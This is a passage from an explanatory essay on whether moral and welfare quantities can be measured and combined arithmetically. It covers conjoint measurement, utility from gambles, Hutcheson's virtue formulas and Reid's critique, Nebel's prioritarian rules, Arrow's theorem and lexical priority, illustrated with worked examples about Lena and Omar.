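Caldini (2020), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, proves a theorem of this kind and connects it to work by the economist Ragnar Frisch in 1926. The theorem requires a range of options without gaps, because otherwise there may be no job exactly halfway between two others. It also requires improvements to combine consistently. Suppose that moving from a to b is a greater improvement than moving from d to e, and that moving from b to c is a greater improvement than moving from e to f. Then moving from a to c must be a greater improvement than moving from d to f. Addition applies to the moves because one can follow another, even though the jobs themselves are never combined.

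Many economists distrusted such comparisons, because Lena's choice between two jobs shows which she prefers but not by how much. Caldini recounts that by 1950 most had followed Vilfredo Pareto in using only rankings, which are enough to explain what people buy. Maurice Allais protested that economists could not properly study taxation, insurance or income transfers with rankings alone. Lena's judgments about differences come from introspection, but they can be tested, because no interval scale represents her answers about a, b, c, d, e and f if they are inconsistent.

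### Conjoint measurement

Conjoint measurement recovers differences from a ranking of things that vary in two respects. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* credits it to Debreu in 1960 and to Luce and Tukey in 1964. Luce (1965) gives an example from physics. Suppose we could tell which of two moving objects has more kinetic energy, but had no scale for mass or speed. If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, we can give each mass and each speed a number so that the object with the higher sum always has more energy. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

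We can try the same with envy. Suppose Lena's envy depends on how large a raise someone gets and on how close she is to that person. She ranks nine cases from 1, the weakest envy, to 9, the strongest.

| | Stranger | Colleague | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small raise | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium raise | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Large raise | 4 | 8 | 9 |

At first sight the table looks orderly, because a larger raise or a closer relationship always means more envy. But no sum can represent it. Suppose there were numbers f for the raises and g for the relationships. The table would then require:

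- f(medium) + g(stranger) > f(small) + g(colleague), because 3 is above 2;
- f(large) + g(colleague) > f(medium) + g(friend), because 8 is above 7.

If we add these inequalities, f(medium) and g(colleague) cancel, leaving f(large) + g(stranger) > f(small) + g(friend). But Lena ranks a small raise for a friend (fifth) above a large raise for a stranger (fourth), so her ranking fails this test, which is called double cancellation. Relabelling the nine ranks can't help, because the argument uses only their order.

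If Lena swapped the fourth and fifth cases, the ranking would pass. We could then score the raises 0, 5 and 8 and the relationships 0, 4 and 6, and the sums would put all nine cases in the right order. But scores of 0, 11 and 14 for the raises and 0, 10 and 12 for the relationships would give the same order, so a small table limits which numbers we can use but doesn't narrow them to a single set.

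To get an interval scale, we need raises of many sizes. We start with a small raise for a colleague and find the larger raise for a stranger that Lena envies equally. We then give the colleague that larger raise, find the stranger's raise that Lena envies equally, and repeat. Each step from one raise to the next makes up for the same difference between a stranger and a colleague, so the raises are equally spaced on the scale.

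The company could improve its scoring table in a similar way by asking its managers which gains on one criterion would exactly offset which losses on another. If the answers pass the tests, the scores are no longer arbitrary, though they represent the managers' priorities rather than profit. Larger tables need further tests similar to double cancellation.

### Preferences over gambles

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles can also yield an interval scale. Suppose Lena prefers a permanent job to a temporary one, and a temporary job to unemployment. We offer her either a guaranteed temporary job or a gamble between the permanent job and unemployment, and change the odds until she is indifferent. If that takes a 70% chance of the permanent job, and we set the utility of the permanent job at 1 and of unemployment at 0, the temporary job has a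 utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

If we had chosen 100 and 20 instead of 1 and 0, the temporary job would have a utility of 76. On both scales, it is 70% of the way from unemployment to the permanent job. The method requires the expected utility axioms discussed under incomplete rankings, including completeness and independence, as well as continuity, which guarantees that some odds make Lena indifferent.

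We can test predictions based on this number. A coin toss between the temporary job and unemployment has an average utility of 0.35, so Lena should be indifferent between it and a 35% chance of the permanent job. People's choices often violate independence. In 1953 Allais, the defender of measurable utility, published the best-known example, in which many people's choices between gambles fit no utility function of this kind.

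### Does this utility measure how good something is?

In 1955 John Harsanyi used gambles to argue for utilitarianism. He proved that if each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the axioms, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is, then society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities. This seems to show that adding up well-being follows from modest assumptions.

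Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. Suppose well-being can be measured on its own scale, and everyone ranks gambles by the average square root of their well-being. They would be indifferent between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 16, although the gamble averages 8. Now consider two people who have well-being of 1 and 9 in one outcome and 4 and 5 in another. The first outcome has more total well-being, by 10 to 9. But if society gives both people equal weight, then under Harsanyi's theorem it must add the square roots and choose the second outcome, by 4.24 to 4. So the theorem is compatible with a society that gives up some total well-being for a more equal distribution.

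Harsanyi thought that the risks people will take to get something show how much it matters to them. Broome's defence is more fundamental, because he doubts that we have a clear idea of amounts of good apart from how we weigh gains and losses. Choices under risk are one of the main situations in which we do this weighing. If he is right, the utilities give "how much better" a precise meaning it lacked before.

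The disagreement therefore depends on whether well-being has a scale besides the one gambles give. Suppose Lena says that moving from unemployment to a temporary job would be only half as great an improvement as moving straight to a permanent one. This conflicts with the 0.7 from her gambles, and Sen and Weymark can attribute the difference to her dislike of risk. But if comparisons like hers are meaningless, and no natural way of combining lives provides a scale either, then the supposed scale behind the square roots represents nothing, and Broome's view is hard to reject. Ordinary judgments support Sen and Weymark, because it makes sense to say that someone is cautious even about their own well-being.

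### Michell's objection

Psychologists rarely run tests such as double cancellation before they treat scores as quantities. Joel Michell has argued for decades that this is a serious scientific failure, because whether an attribute such as anxiety has a quantitative structure is an empirical question and researchers assume the answer. The course text *Measurement Theory* reports that, from this perspective, conjoint measurement offers a stronger foundation than standard practice. It also cites Sijtsma's comment that taking the objection seriously would require major changes in psychology.

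One reply appeals to construct validation, in which researchers check whether questionnaire scores correlate with the things they should and not with others. Anna Alexandrova has used it to defend well-being scales. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, argue that this defence works only if evidence may change our theory of what well-being is, which many moral philosophers deny. Construct validation is also a weak answer to Michell, because a correlation doesn't show that the steps on a scale are equal. Mohs numbers correlate with the results of grinding tests, but the steps between minerals are still unequal.

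Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh gave a better reply in 2004, arguing that psychologists do test quantitative structure when they fit statistical models that assume it. In the Rasch model, for instance, the chance that someone answers a question correctly depends on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Answers that don't fit this pattern count against the model.

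Michell responded that the distances in the Rasch model come from randomness in the answers. If people always answered correctly when their ability exceeded the question's difficulty, the results would show only an order, so we would learn less about distances from a more precise test. The bell curve in happiness research raises a similar problem, because the distances come from an assumption about how people vary and not from their answers. A good fit is some evidence for these distances, but other assumptions about the randomness may fit equally well and give different distances.

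Michell is right that usefulness and correlation don't show that an attribute is quantitative. But Larroulet Philippi's calculations show that researchers can often defend a comparison of averages without establishing that the steps on the scale are equal. Psychologists still disagree about the matter, and *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement* (Uher, Arnulf and Hanfstingl, 2025) collects new contributions from several sides.

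### What an interval scale allows

If a scale of well-being passes the relevant tests, it allows the same kinds of statement as degrees Celsius. We can compare the averages of two groups and say that one improvement is twice as great as another, but not that one person is twice as happy as another or that happiness rose by 10%. We also cannot compare the total well-being of populations of different sizes.

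We can add gains and losses if they are in the same unit. Suppose a policy raises Omar's well-being from 3 to 5 and lowers Lena's from 8 to 7. The net gain is 1, and it remains 1 if we shift the zero point of either person's scale. But if each person's scale has its own unit, we could multiply all of Lena's numbers by 3. Her loss would then be 3, and the policy would produce a net loss of 1.

Lena's choices between gambles show how she weighs her own prospects, but not how her gains compare with Omar's, so gambles give each person a separate scale. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, propose a principle for connecting these scales. If two people have the same income, health and other relevant attributes, and the same preferences over gambles, they are equally well off. This lets us put everyone who shares Lena's preferences on her scale. If Omar's preferences differ, the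 principle alone doesn't show how to compare him with Lena.

We could instead score everyone's best possible life 1 and worst possible life 0, but this assumes that the distance between the two is the same for everyone. If Omar is content in almost any circumstances and Lena's happiness depends heavily on her circumstances, the method would exaggerate his gains and losses compared with hers.

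## Multiplying moral quantities

Moral arithmetic involves multiplication as well as addition. Planners multiply a benefit by the number of people who receive it, and economists multiply it by the chance that it will happen. In 1725 the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson wrote formulas for virtue itself.

### Hutcheson's formulas

Hutcheson's *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) treats all virtue as a form of benevolence, the desire for other people's happiness. Hutcheson wrote the amount of public good that someone produces as M = B × A, where B is their benevolence and A is their ability to do good. Virtue is then the good produced divided by that ability, or B = M/A.

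Suppose we measure good in meals for hungry people. A rich merchant could provide 10,000 meals a year and provides 1,000, so his virtue is 0.1. A poor weaver could provide 50 and provides 40, so his virtue is 0.8. The weaver is eight times as virtuous as the merchant, even though the merchant does 25 times as much good.

Hutcheson defended dividing by ability by comparing a small kindness to a barren farm's yield. We admire the kindness far more when we learn that it was all the person could do, but we don't like the farm any better when we learn that it yields as much as it can.

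He also corrected for self-interest. If the merchant gave partly to win customers, and would have given less otherwise, we subtract his private gain from the good he did. A gain worth 200 meals lowers his virtue to 800/10,000, or 0.08. If the weaver had to give something up, we add his sacrifice. A sacrifice worth 5 meals raises his virtue to 45/50, or 0.9.

These corrections can raise a person's virtue above 1, the value for perfect virtue. People reach 1 by doing all the good in their power, and Hutcheson held that nobody can exceed it. But if the weaver's sacrifice is worth 15 meals, his virtue is 55/50, or 1.1. Hutcheson also used the formulas for vice, with hatred in place of benevolence. In a modernised edition, *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (2011), the editor Jonathan Bennett points out the absurd result that murdering someone out of hatred becomes less wicked if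 the murderer also hopes to inherit the victim's money.

Hutcheson left the formulas out of the fourth edition. He explained in its preface that they "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers".

### Reid's account of quantity

Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister who later became a leading philosopher, explained what was wrong with such formulas in *An Essay on Quantity* (1748). Its full title mentions a treatise that applies ratios to virtue and merit. Reid doesn't name the treatise, but Hutcheson's fits the description.

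Reid defined quantity as what can be measured, because he thought some writers' definition, whatever can be more or less, was too wide. Pain has degrees, but patients cannot tell a doctor how much pain they have in the way they can say when it began. To measure pain, we would need a standard degree of it that everyone recognised, and we would have to be able to tell whether another pain was a half or a fifth of that standard, not only whether it was less. In modern terms, Reid required a ratio scale and did not count a ranking as measurement.

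He called a quantity "proper" if we measure it by its own kind. Length is proper, because we measure it with other lengths, such as inches and feet. He grouped length with area and volume as "extension", and the only other proper quantities he recognised were duration, number and proportion.

Speed is an "improper" quantity. We can see that one body moves faster than another, but nothing in the speeds themselves tells us that one is double the other. We get a ratio only by bringing in distance and time, and saying that a body has twice the speed if it covers twice the distance in the same time. Reid therefore wanted the definition of any improper quantity to include its measure, as Newton's definitions did. He set two conditions for giving something a measure in this way:

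- it must have degrees of greater and less;
- it must be related to a proper quantity, so that the two rise and fall together and every degree of one corresponds to a definite amount of the other.

Virtue and merit meet the first condition but not the second, because nobody has found exact measures for the feelings and desires they depend on. Hutcheson's B = M/A has the same form as the definition of speed, distance divided by time. We can measure distance and time without knowing the speed, but nobody had measured the public good that people produce or their ability to produce it. Until someone does, Reid wrote, such formulas only "ring Changes upon Words" and add nothing to our knowledge.

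The meals in the example supply the missing measure. The weaver's 0.8 is the share he provides of the meals he could provide, so it is a legitimate improper quantity. Whether it also measures his virtue is a separate question, which Reid's discussion of a dispute in physics helps to answer.

Mathematicians had long argued about the force of a moving body. Newton's followers said it was proportional to the body's velocity, and Leibniz's followers said it was proportional to the square of the velocity. If the velocity doubles, the force doubles on the first view and quadruples on the second. Both sides agreed that a faster body has more force, but this does not settle what "double the force" means, and no experiment can settle it until somebody defines a measure. Reid concluded that the two sides disagreed about a definition, not a fact. He compared Leibniz's followers to someone who calls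 24 inches a foot and therefore says that a yard contains a foot and a half.

Leibniz had tried to prove his view by arguing that the whole effect of a force is the height to which it raises a body, which is proportional to the square of the velocity. Reid replied that one could just as well call the velocity the whole effect. Besides, gravity is weaker at the equator than at Leipzig, so a body thrown upwards at the same velocity rises higher there. By Leibniz's reasoning, it would have more force at the equator.

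Reid preferred Newton's measure because it was simpler and closer to the ordinary meaning of "force", but he did not think either definition could be false. Physicists now use both quantities, which they call momentum and kinetic energy. They have better reasons than simplicity and ordinary usage, because both quantities appear in laws of nature. For example, the total momentum of two colliding bodies is the same before and after the collision.

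Two people may likewise agree that the weaver is more virtuous than the merchant but disagree about whether he is 8 times as virtuous or, if we square the ratios, 64 times. Nobody has found a law about virtue that favours either number.

Reid doubted that anyone would ever measure pleasure, beauty or the affections. But he accepted that we can measure the chances in a lottery by counting equally likely outcomes. This is enough for measuring utility with gambles, where each level of Lena's utility corresponds to a definite chance of a permanent job. So if her choices satisfy the axioms, her utility meets both of Reid's conditions.

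### Why lengths do not form a field

When Reid says we can multiply a length, he means we can double or triple it. Multiplying one length by another gives an area, which is one reason lengths do not form a field.

If we stipulate instead that the product of two lengths is another length, the result depends on the unit. Multiplying 3 metres by 2 metres gives 6 metres, but the same calculation in centimetres gives 300 × 200 = 60,000 centimetres, or 600 metres. This happens because a field needs an element 1, which leaves every other element unchanged when we multiply by it, and no particular length is a natural choice for that element.

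Schmidt (2024), in *Species of structure and physical dimensions*, describes the structure that amounts of a physical quantity do have, building on a proposal by the mathematician Terence Tao. Amounts of one kind form a one-dimensional ordered vector space over the real numbers. We can add and scale them, as in any vector space, and every amount is a multiple of whichever positive amount we choose as the unit. The space includes negative amounts, which make sense for voltages and changes in length, but not for the length of a rod.

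Multiplying or dividing amounts of different kinds gives an amount of a new kind. A voltage divided by a current is a resistance, measured in volts per ampere, or ohms. *Magnitudes Reborn* (2019) places the products of two kinds of quantity in their own one-dimensional space. *The algebraic structure of quantity calculus* (2016) defines addition only within a single kind, so we can add metres to metres but not to square metres.

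If we divide one length by another, the units cancel and leave a pure number. For example, 6 metres divided by 2 metres is 3. These ratios are real numbers and form a field, but the lengths themselves do not. The same is true of amounts of envy if they have the same structure as lengths.

### Products that ethics uses

Most products in ethics multiply an amount by a pure number.

| Product | Pure number | Amount |
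|---|---|---|
| Chance of a benefit × its value | The chance | The value |
| Number of people × benefit to each | The number of people | The benefit |
| Weight × benefit | The weight | The benefit |

The result is the same kind of quantity as before, so we can add it to others of that kind. A 10% chance of a benefit of 50 is worth 5, and adding a guaranteed benefit of 3 brings the total to 8. Hutcheson's formula works the same way. If perfect virtue is 1, the good produced and the ability to produce it must have the same unit, and virtue is the ratio of the first to the second, which is a pure number.

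Hutcheson observed that the good a gift does depends on both its size and the recipient's poverty, which is why gifts from the rich to the poor are the most useful. We can express poverty as a weight, a pure number, by dividing a reference income, say 20,000 euros, by the person's income. Someone who earns 10,000 euros then has a weight of 2, and someone who earns 80,000 has a weight of ¼. If the richer person gives the poorer one 100 euros, the weighted loss is 25 euros and the weighted gain is 200. A different reference income would change all the weights by the same factor, so the gain would still be eight times the loss.

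Multiplying by a pure number does not guarantee that the product makes sense. For example, multiplying a level of well-being by the number of people at that level requires a natural zero and a way of adding well-being across people. Averages weighted by probability don't need a natural zero, because the probabilities add up to 1.

In some products, neither factor is a pure number. If a pain of strength 4 lasts three hours, we can multiply strength by duration to get 12 "pain-hours", a new kind of quantity, just as multiplying two lengths gives an area. A pain of strength 6 that lasts two hours also comes to 12. But this calculation requires a ratio scale of strength. If the zero is arbitrary, we could lower both strengths by 1, and the totals would be 9 and 10 instead of equal.

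Multiplying two people's gains can require less information than adding them. John Nash used such a product in his 1950 theory of bargaining. Suppose one agreement gives Lena a gain of 2 and Omar a gain of 6, and another gives Lena 3 and Omar 5. The products are 12 and 15, so the second agreement ranks higher. If we measure Omar's gains in a unit one tenth the size, the products become 120 and 150, and the ranking stays the same. The sums were both 8, but they become 62 and 53, so adding now favors the first agreement. The product therefore gives a ranking even if nothing fixes Lena's unit relative to Omar's, although this doesn't show that the ranking is fair.

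### Barzilai's objection to utility scales

Jonathan Barzilai, an industrial engineer, argues that economists' utility scales allow neither addition nor multiplication. *On the Mathematical Modelling of Measurement* (2006) compares a field to a calculator with two buttons, one for addition and one for multiplication. If the things we measure have only one operation, they can support only a one-button calculator. *Preference Function Modelling* (2010) gives the general rule, which Barzilai calls the principle of reflection, that we may apply an operation to the numbers if and only if it corresponds to an operation on the things measured. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory has a single operation, which combines two outcomes into a gamble. Barzilai therefore concludes that much of game theory and economics has no foundation.

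This operation takes two outcomes and a chance, which is already a number. These inputs are enough to define both addition and multiplication by a number. Suppose we set the utility of unemployment at 0, and on that scale a part-time job has a utility of 0.2 and a temporary job 0.7.

- To halve the utility of the temporary job, we toss a coin between that job and unemployment. The gamble has a utility of 0.35.
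- To add the utilities of the two jobs, we look for a third job such that a coin toss between it and unemployment is exactly as good as a coin toss between the first two. The toss between the first two has a utility of 0.45, so the third job has a utility of 0.9, which is 0.7 + 0.2.

We never have to multiply one utility by another, and neither does the theory of expected utility.

Barzilai also objects that multiplication is repeated addition only for whole numbers, so an operation like laying rods end to end cannot provide multiplication. The objection is correct about multiplying two elements of a field. But *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) uses Hölder's method of counting copies to show how order and concatenation define every ratio and multiple that measurement needs.

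Barzilai's own proposal supports this answer. He accepts one-dimensional vector spaces for length, but for preference he recommends a line of points without a natural zero. We can add the differences between points on such a line and multiply them by numbers, but the sum of two points is undefined. An interval scale has this structure, and it is the kind of scale we get from gambles.

Barzilai is right to warn about undefined sums, such as the total utility of several players whose scales are unrelated, but he applies the warning too widely. In one of his examples, a player chooses between two rows in a table of utilities, 1 and 2 in the first and 3 and 0 in the second, while an opponent with opposite interests chooses the column. If both play as well as they can, the game is worth 1.5 to the player. This value is halfway between the player's worst and best outcomes on every scale, so the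 player learns something definite from it, even though, as Barzilai objects, we can make it any number by moving the zero.

The principle of reflection is also too strict about the steps of a calculation. Economists often calculate marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of some good, although they say utility is only ordinal. Barzilai considers this an error that undermines the standard theory of what consumers buy. Katzner (2014), in *Ordinal utility and the traditional theory of consumer demand*, agrees that marginal utilities mean nothing by themselves but replies that their ratios are meaningful.

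Suppose Omar has 2 kilos of apples and 6 kilos of pears, and multiplying the two amounts gives his utility, 12. His marginal utility is 6 per kilo for apples and 2 per kilo for pears, so he would give up pears for apples at a rate of three kilos to one. If we cube all his utilities, their order stays the same. Both marginal utilities become 432 times as large, but the rate of exchange is still three to one. Only this rate has to stay the same, because the conclusion uses only the rate. The argument assumes that Omar's preferences vary smoothly, since a finite list of his choices would not determine the rate.

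### Doubling welfare or halving the unit

According to Nebel, your level of well-being is not a number, and neither is your height. If both were numbers, your well-being would have to be greater than, less than or equal to your height, which makes no sense. We use numbers only once we choose a way to represent levels of well-being or height.

The standard framework for comparing outcomes, which Amartya Sen developed, assigns each person a number for how well off they are in each outcome and ranks the outcomes using these numbers. Suppose Lena is at 2 and Omar is at 6, and we double both numbers. The new numbers, 4 and 12, could mean that both people are twice as well off, or that they are as well off as before and we have halved the unit. Sen pointed out in 1977 that the framework cannot distinguish these two cases.

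Economists usually require that doubling the numbers that represent everyone's well-being in every outcome leave the ranking of the outcomes unchanged. This is obviously right if the doubling is only a change of unit. But that the ranking would also stay the same if everyone really were twice as well off is a substantive ethical claim. Nebel separates this claim from the point about units by ranking outcomes according to people's degrees of well-being instead of numbers. Degrees of well-being have no unit to change, so doubling them is a real improvement or, for people whose lives are bad, a real loss.

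He compares this with exponential decay. Suppose half of a radioactive sample decays every hour. This is still true if we call the hour 60 minutes, but if we wait twice as long, only a quarter of the sample is left. The hour has a special role in the law for this sample, but it is not a natural unit of time.

### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express this is to add the square roots of people's well-being. Doubling everyone's well-being multiplies every square root by the same factor, so no ranking changes. But negative numbers have no real square roots, so this method cannot handle lives that are bad for the people who live them. More generally, if well-being can be negative, only discontinuous prioritarian rankings, such as the view that gives the worst off absolute priority, can stay unchanged when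 everyone's well-being is doubled.

Nebel's solution is to reject the requirement for real changes in well-being. His example is a rule called Kolm-Pollak prioritarianism. We choose a positive amount of well-being, λ, and divide each person's well-being by it to get a pure number x. Each person's score is −e^(−x), and we add up the scores. We have to divide by λ because an exponent must be a pure number; e to the power of 3 metres makes no sense.

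Suppose λ is 10. The table shows the average score per person, and higher scores are better.

| | Equal outcome | Unequal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original levels | All at 10: −0.368 | Half at 5, half at 20: −0.371 |
| Everyone half as well off | All at 5: −0.607 | Half at 2.5, half at 10: −0.573 |

The equal outcome is better at the original levels, but the unequal one is better when everyone is half as well off. If we had only doubled the unit, λ would have halved from 10 to 5 along with the numbers for everyone's well-being, and the equal outcome would still be better. The rule's ranking therefore doesn't depend on the choice of unit, and the rule needs no more than a ratio scale.

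The reversal may seem odd, since halving everyone's well-being seems a poor reason to care less about the worse off. A defender of the rule could reply that the gap between the two halves of the population has shrunk from 15 to 7.5, and that smaller gaps matter less.

The size of λ is harder to settle, because nothing about well-being itself singles out one amount. Someone might also argue that we could never tell whether everyone is twice as well off as we think, so we could not know a ranking that depended on this. Nebel replies that some rankings may be unknowable, and that we can also infer the size of λ from our judgments about which outcomes are better. Physicists can use known laws to show that certain changes of scale are undetectable, but in ethics we are still trying to find the laws.

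He accepts that a theory without special amounts is simpler, and that this counts in its favour. His argument shows that the rule is meaningful, but a prioritarian still needs a reason to choose one value of λ over another.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into an overall ranking can meet four conditions. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. It must rank one option above another if the first is better for everyone. It must compare two options only by how individuals rank those two. And it must not make anyone a dictator, whose ranking always prevails. Sen's influential explanation was that individual rankings contain too little information. On the usual view, we can escape the theorem only by comparing different people's well-being, and it does not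 help to measure separately for each person how much better one option is than another.

Nebel describes a rule that avoids the problem without such comparisons. For each person, we choose a level of that person's well-being. The option that puts more people above their levels is better. If the numbers are equal, we choose the option that is better for Lena. If she is equally well off in both, we choose the one that is better for Omar, and if he is too, the one that is better for Ruth.

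| | Lena | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Below her level | Above his level | Above her level |
| Plan B | Above her level | Below his level | Below her level |

Plan A wins by two to one although Plan B is better for Lena, so she is not a dictator. An option that is better for everyone puts at least as many people above their levels as the other option does, and it wins any tie because it is better for Lena. We can apply the rule without knowing whether Lena is better off than Omar. Similarly, we can count how many objects in one group are hotter than boiling water and how many in another are heavier than a kilogram without comparing heat with weight.

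This is consistent with Arrow's proof, which covers only rules that use people's rankings of the options. Nebel's rule also uses where each option falls relative to a fixed level of well-being. The standard framework excludes such rules by requiring the overall ranking to stay the same whenever one person's numbers change but their order does not. Nebel rejects this requirement for the reason given earlier, that raising someone above a level can be a real change rather than a relabelling.

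The rule is unattractive because, in a tie, the smallest gain for Lena outweighs any loss to Omar and Ruth. Nebel offers a better rule if we can measure differences in well-being for each person separately. We choose an amount for each person, divide that person's gain or loss by it, and add the results. Suppose a policy gives Omar a gain of twice his amount and Lena a loss of one and a half times hers. The total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the policy is an improvement. We can add the two ratios because they are pure numbers, even if Omar's gain and Lena's loss have no common unit.

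The result depends heavily on the amounts we choose. If Lena's amount were half as large, her loss would count as 3 and the policy would make things worse. Nebel is right that the rule makes sense without any comparison between Lena's well-being and Omar's. But we would still need a reason to weight the two amounts equally, and the most natural reason would be that Lena's amount is as good for her as Omar's is for him, which is a comparison between their well-being.

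## Goods that no amount of a lesser good can match

On an additive scale, enough small benefits outweigh any large one. Suppose curing a mild headache is worth 1 and saving a life is worth 10 million. Curing 11 million headaches is then better than saving a life. Someone who finds this absurd could value a life at 10 billion instead, but then 11 billion headaches would be enough. Many philosophers conclude that some goods are better than any amount of certain others. Such views violate the Archimedean axiom, so no additive scale of real numbers can represent them. In some cases the real numbers can't represent even the ranking.

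### Higher pleasures, dignity and liberty

Huemer explains in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that, on the standard reading of John Stuart Mill, intellectual pleasures are better than merely sensory ones, whatever the quantities. The Archimedean axiom requires that enough copies of a small difference make up for any large one. An hour of mild sensory pleasure is better than an hour with no pleasure, so the axiom implies that enough hours of mild pleasure would be at least as good as an hour reading a great poem, which Mill, on this reading, denies.

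Immanuel Kant distinguished between price and dignity. We can replace a thing that has a price with something of equal value, but a person has dignity and so has no equivalent. If a euro is better than nothing but no number of euros makes up for a person, the Archimedean axiom fails again. Kant's claim could also mean that we can't compare persons with money at all, and then completeness fails too. The claim doesn't imply that two people have twice the dignity of one, so it is doubtful that dignity comes in amounts that we could add.

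John Rawls held that a just society may not trade basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, for wealth. He called this a lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. We compare two societies by their liberties first, and by income only to break a tie. An extra euro a year for everyone is an improvement, but no number of extra euros makes up for a lost liberty. Rawls limited this priority to societies with reasonably favourable conditions, so the axiom might still hold in very poor ones.

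Knutsson (2016) lists many other supporters of such views, including Hutcheson, who wrote the formulas for virtue. W. D. Ross thought virtue was better than any amount of pleasure. Several philosophers make a similar claim about evils, for example that torture is worse than any number of mild headaches. A few believe that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering.

In population ethics, these views can avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that any population with wonderful lives is worse than some much larger population with lives barely worth living. Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* distinguishes two versions. If wonderful lives are strongly superior to barely good ones, one wonderful life is better than any number of barely good lives. If they are only weakly superior, some number of wonderful lives, perhaps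 a million, is better than any number of barely good ones. Even weak superiority rules out adding up the values of lives as real numbers, because enough barely good lives would then exceed the total for a million wonderful ones.

### Debreu's proof

In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that real numbers can't represent some rankings, even when the numbers only have to give the order and don't have to add up. Suppose two real numbers describe each society, one for its liberty and one for its income, and liberty has lexical priority. A society at (3, 0) then ranks above one at (2, 1,000,000). Dean's lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2* give a short proof that no real-valued function represents this ranking.

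1. Suppose u exists. At any level of liberty h, the society (h, 2) is better than (h, 1), so u(h, 2) is greater than u(h, 1). These two numbers are the ends of an interval.
2. If k is a higher level of liberty than h, then (k, 1) is better than (h, 2). The interval for k therefore lies entirely above the interval for h, and no two intervals overlap.
3. There is a fraction between any two different real numbers. We can therefore choose a fraction from each interval, and different levels of liberty get different fractions.
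4. This would require at least as many fractions as real numbers. But we can put all the fractions in a list, and no list contains every real number, because we can always write down a decimal that differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. So u does not exist.

Lunkenheimer and colleagues would have needed a proof like this for envy. Unlike the argument from incomparability, such a proof applies even though every pair of societies is ranked.

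Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits Debreu and Garrett Birkhoff with the general result that a complete and transitive ranking can be represented in the real numbers if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset. This is a set of options that we can put in a list such that, whenever x is better than y, some option z on the list satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y.

If there is such a list, we can build u from it. For each zₙ, we give an option 1/2ⁿ if it is at least as good as zₙ, and another 1/2ⁿ if it is better than zₙ. The total can't exceed 2, and a better option always gets a higher total, because at least one item on the list separates it from the worse one. The lexical ranking of societies has no such list. For each level of liberty h, the list would have to include an option between (h, 1) and (h, 2), and only societies with exactly that level of liberty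 lie between them, so the list would have to include a different option for every real number.

The proof depends on the higher good varying continuously. If it comes in whole units, such as lives saved, the real numbers can represent the ranking. For example, we can score a policy that saves h lives and cures m headaches as h + m/(m + 1). The fraction is always below 1, so no number of cured headaches makes up for a life. The order of decimals is also lexical. The first digit after the decimal point makes 0.35 greater than 0.29, whatever digits follow.

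But these scores do not add, since one cured headache scores 1/2 and two score 2/3 rather than 1. Rawls's basic liberties are also closer to a short list of rights than to a continuous quantity, so Debreu's result may not apply to them. For most lexical views in ethics, real numbers can represent the order of goods but not their sums.

### Ordered lists of numbers

The simplest way to keep addition is to use two numbers instead of one. We write a policy that saves 3 lives and cures 200 headaches as (3, 200), and one that saves 2 lives and cures 5 million headaches as (2, 5,000,000). The policy with the larger first entry is better, and the second entry breaks ties. We combine the policies by adding each entry separately, which gives (5, 5,000,200). Adding the same pair to both sides of a comparison never changes which entry is the first to differ, or by how much, so independence holds. The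 pairs satisfy every axiom for addition except the Archimedean one. Erik Carlson developed a theory of measurement for such rankings in 2010.

Lists also extend the theory of choices between gambles. The usual theory assumes continuity, which in this case means that some chance of saving a life is exactly as good as curing one headache for certain. If lives have lexical priority, any positive chance of saving a life is better than the cure and a zero chance is worse, so no chance is exactly as good. In 1954 Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity assumption and found that utilities become ordered lists of numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had briefly considered the idea, according to Pedersen and Alexander.

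### Calculating with ω

We can also turn each list into a single number by using a number ω (omega) that is greater than every real number. If a life is worth ω and a cured headache is worth 1, the two policies have these values:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy A: 3 lives and 200 headaches | 3ω + 200 |
| Policy B: 2 lives and 5 million headaches | 2ω + 5,000,000 |
| Both policies | 5ω + 5,000,200 |
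| A coin toss between them | 2.5ω + 2,500,100 |
| A minus B | ω − 4,999,800 |

The last value is positive because ω is greater than 4,999,800, so policy A is better. Policy A would still be better even if B cured a trillion headaches.

These numbers do not form a field, because ω × ω is ω², which is not of the form aω + b. But if we write ω for x, they all belong to a field we have already met, the rational functions R(x), in which x is greater than every constant. Hammond uses the same field in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, but writes it with ε (epsilon), which equals 1/ω and is infinitesimal, meaning that it is positive but smaller than every positive real number. He describes the field as the simplest ordered field that contains the real numbers and an infinitesimal. Comparing A and B doesn't require a field, but one becomes useful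 if probabilities can be infinitesimal, because we then have to multiply ε by ω.

If we divide all the values by ω, policy A becomes 3 + 200ε. Rizza (2015) uses numbers of this form in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* to represent the ranking in Debreu's proof. A society with liberty r and income s gets the value r + εs. If two societies differ in liberty, the difference in r is a positive real number, which is greater than any real multiple of ε, so income can't reverse the ranking. If they have the same liberty, the one with more income ranks higher.

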